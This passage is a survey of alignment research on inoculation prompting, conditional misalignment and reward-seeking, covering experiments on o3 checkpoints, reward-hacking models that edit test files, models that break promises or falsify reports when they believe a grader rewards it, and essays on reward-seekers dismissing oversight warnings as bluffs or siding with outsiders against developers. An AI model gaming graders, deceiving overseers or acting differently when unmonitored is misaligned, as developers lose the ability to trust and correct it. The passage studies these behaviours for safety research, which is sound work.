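An instruction's effect can also depend on what the model learned earlier. Tan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers with "You are Alice" in the prompt, and it continued to speak Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same training made it speak German as Bob too. The Alice prompt therefore kept the model from speaking German as Bob only when it had already learned to associate Alice with German.

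### Why the instruction reduces what the model learns

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the model to change in general. The usual training loss shows why this could happen. The loss is -log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next word, and its derivative with respect to the model's score for that word is p - 1. If the model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.001 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the derivative has a size of 0.999 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. The same example therefore pushes the score up about a tenth as strongly when the instruction is present.

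Wichers and colleagues develop this into a rough theory. Let T₀ be the amount of a trait that the model shows before training, T₁ the amount afterwards, and T* the amount that the training data rewards. They assume that training brings the trait to T* under the training prompt. If that prompt contains the instruction, the trait changes there by T* - T₀(instruction). A fraction k of this change carries over to the neutral prompt, which gives

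T₁(neutral) - T₀(neutral) = k × (T* - T₀(instruction)).

For example, let the trait start at 10 under the neutral prompt, let the training data reward 90, and let k be 0.8 whenever the training prompt contains an instruction:

| Training prompt | Trait under that prompt before training | Change under that prompt | Trait under the neutral prompt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10 | 80 | 90 |
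| Weak instruction | 20 | 70 | 66 |
| Strong instruction | 80 | 10 | 18 |
| Excessive instruction | 100 | -10 | 2 |

In the first row, the training prompt and the neutral prompt are the same, so the whole change carries over. In the last row, the instruction elicits more of the trait than the training data rewards, so training reduces the trait and leaves the model with less of it than it started with.

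The formula also applies to wanted traits, so an instruction should elicit only the unwanted trait. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were playful and brief. An instruction asking for brevity prevented nearly all the increase in brevity, and the model still became almost as playful as it did without the instruction. When the training answers were empathetic and playful, an instruction asking for playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so a model told to be playful had little empathy left to learn.

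Estimates of k from 32 combinations of training data, instruction and trait were consistently close to 1, though somewhat lower for large changes. In the earlier tests, instructions that elicited the unwanted trait more strongly before training tended to work better as inoculations, with correlations of 0.57 in two cases, 0.69 in another and 0.90 in a fourth.

The fifth case fits the theory less well. Before training, none of the coding instructions made Qwen 2 cheat, probably because this base model had not learned to follow instructions. It therefore had as much to learn as it would have with a neutral prompt, yet training with the instructions still reduced cheating afterwards. The formula can explain this only by a low k, meaning that the model learned to cheat but its cheating depended on the instruction being present. Instructions about unrelated matters, such as avoiding the programming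 language C#, reduced cheating much less, so a change of prompt alone does not explain the result.

Inoculation might therefore work because the model has little left to learn, or because it learns the trait but shows it only in some contexts. The second possibility is more dangerous because a different prompt could bring the trait back.

### Prompts that bring the trait back

Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, then tested them with several system prompts. The models gave almost no misaligned answers without a system prompt, or with one that asked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Misalignment returned with "You are evil", to some degree with "You write insecure code", and also with "You write secure code".

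That last prompt asks for the opposite of the behaviour in the training data and doesn't mention malice. Tan and colleagues found the result surprising and did not explain it. One possibility is that any mention of writing code resembles the training examples enough to bring back what the model learned from them.

Tan and colleagues found a similar effect in models from an earlier study of emergent misalignment, in which the training prompts seem to have worked as an inoculation. Users in those prompts asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and the models did not become broadly misaligned. But when given the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", these models gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time. The original model, before that training, gave none under the same prompt, which rules out the simple explanation that the trained models were following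 an instruction to behave badly.

Wichers and colleagues' formula can't predict these results because it compares only two contexts, the instruction and one neutral prompt. A prompt about secure code is a third context and may have its own value of k, so a change that hardly carries over to the neutral prompt could carry over strongly to the secure-code prompt.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional Misalignment* that an inoculated model can pass standard tests and still give misaligned answers under harmless prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt. They call this conditional misalignment. A model with a hidden trait can therefore look like one that never learned it when tested with a neutral prompt.

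Inoculation does not always make a model more responsive to requests for the unwanted trait. Wichers and colleagues put the training instruction back and compared inoculated models with ordinarily trained ones. Inoculated Qwen 2.5 cheated more on coding problems, but Qwen 2 and Mixtral showed no significant difference, and the inoculated Reddit model was less abusive than the ordinarily trained one. Inoculation made two of the six models they tested more compliant with requests for the unwanted behaviour.

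### A cue with no earlier meaning

An instruction in ordinary words will always resemble some prompts that users might write. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) therefore invented a "quarantine token", a unit of text that the model had never seen, and taught the model its meaning. They also prevented the model from producing the token, so the model couldn't put itself into the quarantine context.

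The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family in three stages. The first was midtraining, which comes between a model's general training on text and its training as an assistant. In this stage, the model trained on about 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that misbehave in "quarantine mode" and behave well elsewhere. In one document, an AI in this mode tells someone with jaw pain and a heavy left arm to take ibuprofen, and a researcher notes that it would normally send them to emergency services. The model next trained on 200,000 ordinary conversations. Finally, it trained on about 18,000 conversations containing dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt that put it in quarantine mode.

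Without the token, the resulting model gave misaligned answers to 21% of new in-distribution advice questions, which resembled the training questions. Its rate averaged 17% across six out-of-distribution tests on topics such as its goals and its willingness to help with harmful requests. A model that had the same system prompts, spelled with ordinary tokens, but no midtraining on the special documents had rates of 49% and 41%. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better than midtraining on the advice questions and about as well on the other tests.

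O'Brien and colleagues then added cues that resembled the training prompts but did not contain the token:

| System prompt | In-distribution misalignment | Out-of-distribution misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Before the model was trained on dangerous advice, its rates were 0.00 and 0.02 under all four prompts, so the cues had no effect on their own. After that training, the word "quarantine" raised in-distribution misalignment to about the level of the model without midtraining. The three cues have related meanings and also share the phrase "in ... mode", so these figures do not show which similarity mattered more.

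The midtraining documents reduced misalignment even when they did not describe unsafe behaviour. In one set, an AI in quarantine mode relates everything to baking. In another, it keeps mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, and in a third, the mode changes nothing. These three sets reduced misalignment by an average of 9 percentage points in-distribution and 13 out-of-distribution, compared with about 32 and 20 points for the documents about unsafe behaviour. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the model any special context at all.

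Adding more documents did not reliably help. In a separate series of models, misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens and higher again with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the many examples of bad behaviour may eventually outweigh the statements that limit it to quarantine mode. The method also worked inconsistently in a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family.

In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models both for giving dangerous advice and for following formatting instructions, such as avoiding exclamation marks. The models became partly sensitive to the format, and adding formatting instructions to ordinary test questions increased misalignment even without the token. These instructions had accompanied the dangerous advice throughout training, although nobody had intended them as a cue.

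These models often still gave misaligned answers when the prompt negated the quarantine instruction or replaced the token with English synonyms, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. This is evidence against the models having an objective that depends on whether they are in quarantine, because a model with that objective should behave well when told it isn't in quarantine. A simpler explanation is that the models associate certain words with a style of answer.

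### Training with the instruction sometimes absent

When every training example contains the inoculation prompt, the model never gets to practise the wanted behaviour without it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, proposed a remedy for cases in which developers can find a few clean examples, which show the wanted trait and not the unwanted one. They call it stratified inoculation prompting:

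1. Select examples that are almost certainly clean. In the main experiments, these made up 5% of the training data.
2. Repeat them until they fill 25% of the training, so that each one appears about five times.
3. Pair them with many prompts that don't request the unwanted trait. Some are neutral, some are unrelated statements, and some tell the model not to show the trait.
4. Give the remaining examples the usual inoculation prompt, and train on everything together.

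For the delivery robot, this would be like adding training runs in which the lamp is off and the robot delivers correctly. The extra runs help the model distinguish "show the trait" from "show the trait when asked", since ordinary inoculation is consistent with both. Including negated requests also teaches the model that mentioning a trait is different from asking for it.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested six combinations of models and traits. In one, the model was meant to learn to answer in French but not in capital letters. In another, it was meant to learn to include historical context but not the dangerous sports advice that came with it. When the prompt didn't request the unwanted trait, the trait appeared less often than after ordinary inoculation in all six cases, even with kinds of prompt that were absent from training. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted trait, and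 emergent misalignment was lower in all three cases that involved harmful advice.

Repeating the clean examples explained only part of the improvement, because the results improved less when the researchers repeated them equally often but kept the inoculation prompt on all of them. Varying the prompts also mattered. When the unwanted trait was a poetic style, pairing the clean examples with a single standard prompt increased the average leakage of poetry compared with ordinary inoculation, while using varied prompts reduced it.

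Leakage rose substantially when examples with the unwanted trait got into the clean set, because the model was then trained to show the trait under prompts that didn't ask for it. It hardly changed when clean examples received the inoculation prompt by mistake. Developers should therefore leave any example they are unsure about out of the clean set. Even a small clean set can work, since oversampling reduced leakage when clean examples made up only 1% of the data.

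The models still showed the trait when prompted to. To weaken it, Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, and the trait became less common roughly in proportion to the share replaced. They also trained models to show the trait mainly when the inoculation prompt came with a password. Even the most effective wrong password elicited much less of the trait than the right one.

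Stratified inoculation narrows the set of prompts that bring the trait back, but others may exist. The researchers tested a limited collection of prompts and did not search systematically for ones that would break the method. The unwanted trait also remained more common than in a model trained only on clean examples, averaged over all the prompts that did not request it. The researchers built their training data so that they knew exactly which examples were clean, and developers usually don't know this.

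### Agents without a task

An inoculated model usually still has a user's question to answer after the instruction is removed. An ideal agent without any task would have no reason to prefer any action, but a language model in that position must still produce some text, and any of the many habits it learned in training could determine what it writes.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran language agents without an external task. Each agent worked in a continuous loop, with a memory that persisted and feedback from its own earlier output. He made 18 runs with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agents neither stopped nor acted at random. Szeider sorted their behaviour into three patterns:

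- Some organised and carried out projects that lasted many cycles.
- Some investigated how their own thinking worked.
- Some developed increasingly abstract ideas about their own nature.

The pattern depended strongly on the model. Some models followed the same pattern in every run, while others varied. The 18 runs covered six models, or about three runs each, so even perfect consistency is limited evidence that a model would do the same in a hundred runs.

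A consistent pattern also does not show that a model already had a goal of its own. The loop returned the agent's earlier output to it, so an early remark about a project or consciousness could shape everything that followed. The memory and tools were also cues. Researchers could test whether an agent had an objective by interrupting its project, offering another way to reach the same result, and seeing whether the agent took it. They could also change the loop while keeping the model the same, to see how much of the pattern came from the set-up.

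### What a missing cue predicts

If a model learned a trait under an instruction, restoring that instruction will often bring the trait back, although the strength of the effect varied across Wichers and colleagues' models. The instruction's absence is much less informative about the model's behaviour, because an enormous number of prompts lack it. For example, "You are an AI assistant", "You write secure code" and a request for an answer without exclamation marks all lack the inoculation prompt, but they can lead to very different behaviour.

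An average over typical prompts can hide a higher rate of misalignment under a rare prompt. Suppose 2% of the people who use O'Brien and colleagues' model put it "in quarantine mode", and everyone else uses the default prompt. The overall rate of out-of-distribution misalignment would be 0.98 × 0.17 + 0.02 × 0.37, or about 0.174. A test on a random sample of users would give almost the same result as a test with the default prompt alone, but the 2% would get misaligned answers more than twice as often as the others.

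The prompts that brought traits back usually shared a topic, phrase or format with the training examples, so developers who know the training prompts can test similar ones first, including prompts that negate the instruction. They should run each prompt on the model before and after fine-tuning, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their four system prompts, to separate the prompt's own effect from what the model learned. An outsider who has only the finished model doesn't know which prompts to try first. For an agent without a task, even the developer has no single training prompt to base tests on, and the best available guide is how the same model behaved in earlier runs with the same set-up.

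## Frontier models and the absence of a grader

An inoculation prompt appears only where developers add it, but a grader scores a model's work throughout reinforcement learning. The grader can be a program that tests code, another model or a person. After deployment, there is often no grader. If the model has learned to pursue high scores from the grader, its objective then depends on a variable that is absent.

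Such a model is hard to recognise during training. If the grader rewards correct code, a model that aims to help the user and one that aims for a high score will both write correct code. Friedl and colleagues proved that, with this kind of ambiguity, feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee that a model learns the intended goal. Varying the training tasks doesn't help in the way that moving the coin did in CoinRun, because the reward for each new task also comes from the grader.

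### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The definition also covers evaluation graders and monitors that watch a model in deployment. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues carried out the study at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception.

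Reward hacking is the narrower behavior of exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. For example, a coding model might learn to mark every difficult test to be skipped. It could do this out of habit, without representing a grader. A reward-seeker, by contrast, may never cheat if it believes its grader rewards honest work.

A model can seek reward for its own sake, or because a high score protects another goal, for instance by making developers less likely to retrain the model. Højmark and colleagues' definition includes both cases. The two cases look the same while a grader is present, but a model that satisfied graders only to protect another goal has no reason to continue once graders can't affect that goal.

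### Changing the reward an agent sees

In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) proposed an early test of whether an agent pursues a reward signal in its environment. Researchers would train an agent that observes the reward from its previous step, then change the displayed reward after training. The agent would need a memory to track its rewards over several steps.

Suppose the delivery robot has a screen that shows what it earned on its last run. After training, its builders make the screen show 1 for every delivery to the blue depot, regardless of who ordered the parcel. If the robot's goal is stored in its own network, it should keep serving the orders, or fail at both tasks. If its goal refers to the number on the screen, it should learn to take everything to the blue depot. Hubinger wanted to compare such agents with others that had never seen their reward, and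 suggested adding noise to the signal.

Shah and colleagues' experiment with a sphere-visiting agent came close to this test by accident, because the agent could see its negative rewards while it followed the misleading guide. Its behaviour apparently depended more on the guide than on those rewards, but the experiment didn't vary the displayed reward separately from the real one.

A language model usually has no such screen, so it has to use the task and what it has learned about its own training to infer what its grader rewards. To run a similar test, researchers have to change what the model believes about the grader.

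### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The simplest way to do this would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but Højmark and colleagues found that models often recognise such a statement as a test. In one transcript, a model's answer looked loyal to users, but the model had reasoned that it should side with them because graders would reward that.

They therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat some claim as true. One document might say that OpenAI's automatic code graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. The documents described only what people or graders preferred. They left out examples of AIs following those preferences, because the model could have learned to imitate those AIs.

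Teaching a model only what the grader prefers would leave the result ambiguous. The model might start to write comprehensions to please the grader, or because it inferred that users like them too. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a fictional EU law favoured comprehensions. It wrote comprehensions because it inferred that the leadership supported the law.

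The full method therefore sets the grader against a second authority:

1. Choose two incompatible features, such as comprehensions and explicit loops.
2. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and the other authority prefers loops.
3. Train a second copy on documents in which these preferences are exchanged.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks, and count how often each one writes comprehensions.

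If f is the feature, G the grader and D the other authority, the grader gap is

R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) - R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f),

where R is the share of answers that contain f. A positive gap means that the model's choices followed the grader more than the other authority. If the copies wrote comprehensions in 80% and 30% of their answers, the gap would be 50 percentage points.

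When averaging over many tasks, Højmark and colleagues replaced each rate R with its log-odds, log(R / (1 - R)). Percentage points can hide a strong effect when a rate is already near 0 or 1. A 9-point rise increases the log-odds by 0.36 if the rate starts at 50%, but by 2.40 if it starts at 90%.

Each copy's training included about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, for each authority. The other authorities were the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and the fictional EU law, which the researchers expected to matter least. They also tested two other style choices: whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should catch errors or stop when one occurs. None of these choices has a right answer, so a model loses little by following whichever authority it favours.

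### The grader gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, for a total of 144. They tested the copies on 14 coding tasks, some routine and others involving a moral conflict.

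On average, the gap in the grader's favour rose between the early and late checkpoints against each of the other three authorities. The researchers put the probability of each rise at 1.000, to three decimal places. The gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less, so the late checkpoint had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise. On more realistic programming exercises, the probability of a rise was only between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on which authority the grader was compared with. On a task that mixed code with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably fell.

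The overall gap may have risen because the late checkpoint was better at using what it had read. It mentioned the documents' claims more often in its reasoning. When Højmark and colleagues kept only the answers whose reasoning recalled those claims correctly, the average gap still rose, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each authority. But few of the early checkpoint's answers passed this filter, at most 1.1% on each of the ten tasks with a conflict added to the original four. The rise also remained when they compared answers with similar amounts of reasoning.

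### When the grader rewards a broken promise

A preference for one kind of quotation mark is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one task, the model needs a supervisor's permission to finish some code, and gets it only by promising never to use a file-editing tool that the task requires. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

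| Checkpoint | Broken promises when the grader rewards completion | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise less often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but more than twice as often in the other condition. An evaluator who tested only the first condition would have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

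The documents also had side effects on these rates. Both early copies broke their promises much less often than the early checkpoint had before it read any documents, perhaps because reading so much about honesty made honesty more prominent. At the late checkpoint, the 87% was close to the original rate, and the belief that the grader rewarded honesty produced the large change. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

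In a second task, the model had to falsify regulatory reports or face bad consequences, and the grader's supposed preference again mattered much more at the late checkpoint. These figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training as well.

### Models with known habits

Nobody knows in advance how strongly o3 favours its grader, so Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew better. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three. On the other three tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader, but the result also shows that the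 sign of a gap can mislead.

They then tested two reward hackers that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained independently. Both models had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. These are the grader gaps for comprehensions on short Python problems, in percentage points:

| Model | Other authority | Original model | Reward hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Users | 29 | 83 |
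| gpt-oss-120b | Mean of all three | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Users | 0 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Mean of all three | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the hackers' habit of doing so can't directly explain why they adopted the grader's style. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, changed much less, which fits Redwood Research's impression that it had absorbed the training less deeply. On the promise-keeping task, though, the Kimi hacker's gaps were small or negative and very uncertain.

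The method has other weaknesses. A small gap could mean either that a model isn't a reward-seeker or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. The researchers had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results. Most of the tasks were short, and the trend comes from a single training run. Future models might detect that someone has altered their beliefs and hide how they would otherwise behave.

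### Signs of grader awareness in other models

Developers have also found signs that newer models consider their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite the system cards (published safety reports) for two of Anthropic's 2026 models. Early in training, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about what a grader would check and adapted its answer. A monitor of the model's internal activations also detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

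The evidence for Claude Fable 5 is closer to a causal test. Its activations differed between environments that were easy to exploit and those that were harder, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The representation therefore helped the model earn reward, at least in training.

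In a summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues describe both findings as evidence of grader awareness, which is weaker than a direct measurement of reward-seeking. A model can think about its grader and still ignore the grader's preferences. All of these observations also come from training, where a grader was present.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler experiment on checkpoints from the same kind of o3 run. The model has to output a number, and a hint in the prompt indicates that an odd number will earn reward, although this conflicts with the direct instruction. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3.

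The researchers varied the prompt to find out why:

- When they renamed the reward field "cost" or "loss", the model stopped following the hint. It increasingly followed hints labelled "score" or "grade" as training went on.
- When they encoded the hint in a programming language designed to be nearly unreadable, the late checkpoint decoded it and followed it.
- When they added that following the hint would be misaligned and unwanted, the late checkpoint still sometimes did so.
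- When they warned that a human would review the reasoning behind any violation, it sometimes decided that the warning was a bluff.

The first result makes it unlikely that the model was just using whatever extra information it found. But the wording of the instructions had a large effect on the rates, and an artificial choice between odd and even numbers gives the model little to consider except the hint. In the discussion, one reader argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid such an obvious exploit, so the model was probably pursuing the immediate reward. A researcher replied that the model's reasoning was too convoluted to support that, and that its training had given it no reason to avoid exposure. If the researcher is right, the experiment can't show whether the model would stop trying to please graders once they lost power over it.

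### Predictions for a model without a grader

Højmark and colleagues describe the grader's approval as undefined when there is no grader. In the stricter sense used for the diamond maximiser, approval is still defined, because a language model knows what a grader is even when it believes none is present. A model that valued only approval and was certain it couldn't get any would be in the same position as the mouse in a maze without cheese.

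Alex Mallen makes several predictions in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which builds on earlier work with his colleague Buck Shlegeris about which motives training tends to select. He considers it quite plausible that a reward-seeker would act as though it were still in training. Such a model can rarely be certain that nobody will score an answer, so if it cares only about reward, it should behave like the delivery robot that worked only for a rare inspector.

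This prediction is less certain if the model has other motives too. Redwood Research distinguishes reward-seekers that always act as if they were in training from those that give reward less weight as training seems less likely. Suppose a grader would give a misleading report 1 more unit of reward than an honest one, while the model's other motives favour the honest report by 0.2 units. A model of the first type always writes the misleading report. A model of the second type that assigns probability p to being in training favours the misleading report by p - 0.2, so it writes the honest one when p is below 0.2.

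Training should favour the first type, because the second may make less effort whenever it wrongly believes that training is over. But this pressure exists only if the model is sometimes confident during training that training is over. If p had never fallen below 0.5 during training, both models in the example would have written the misleading report every time and received identical rewards, and their behaviour would not have differed until deployment.

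The second type falls back on its other motives. A model with some concern for its users might do more honest work once it stopped trying to impress a grader, while one with a slight interest in long-term power might become more dangerous. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that a model with clear evidence that no reward exists might reflect on what it wants, with unpredictable results. The essay calls behaviour in this situation "quite underdetermined".

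A reward-seeker might also find another source of approval. The same essay warns that an outsider or another AI could promise it a reward for working against its developers, and that promise might take little effort to keep. The essay also considers a more speculative case in which the model receives no offer but expects whoever later gains power to reward those who helped. To reduce this risk, developers could try to train models to respond only to incentives the developers provide.

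The remaining prediction is that the model follows a proxy, as the CoinRun agents did when they ran past the coin. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model may reason about graders during coding tasks that resemble its training, but in ordinary conversation rely on rough rules about what satisfies users. Those rules would still work without a grader. Mallen and Shlegeris also allow that training could produce a mix of motives that together earn high reward, without a general goal of seeking reward. Such a model would be easier to predict in familiar conversations, because everything it relied on would still be present.

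Developers might also prevent the situation from arising by continuing to train a model while people use it, or by training it on realistic examples of deployment. Either would give a reward-seeker a reason to behave well during deployment, because a grader would be present at least some of the time.

### What the grader gap leaves open

Højmark and colleagues measured how sensitive a model is to its beliefs about what the grader rewards, not what it does without a grader. Both copies in each comparison had learned that a grader existed and rewarded some behaviors over others, so two reward-seeking models could have the same gap between their copies and still behave differently once they believed nobody would score them.

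One of the 14 coding tasks comes closer to that condition. Its prompt describes the model as running unmonitored in its successor's training pipeline. The gap in the grader's favour probably still grew between the early and late checkpoints (probability 0.89 to 0.96, depending on which authority the grader is compared with). This fits the prediction that a reward-seeker acts as if it were graded, but the model may not have believed the prompt, and an unmonitored model can still be graded.

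The toy environment varied the chance of a check by changing the percentage of responses that, according to the prompt, somebody would check for compliance with the user's instructions. The model responded somewhat to this figure, but it still sometimes followed the hint when a check was almost certain. Although the likelihood of this kind of oversight varied, the promised reward stayed in the prompt, so the model always had a score to pursue.
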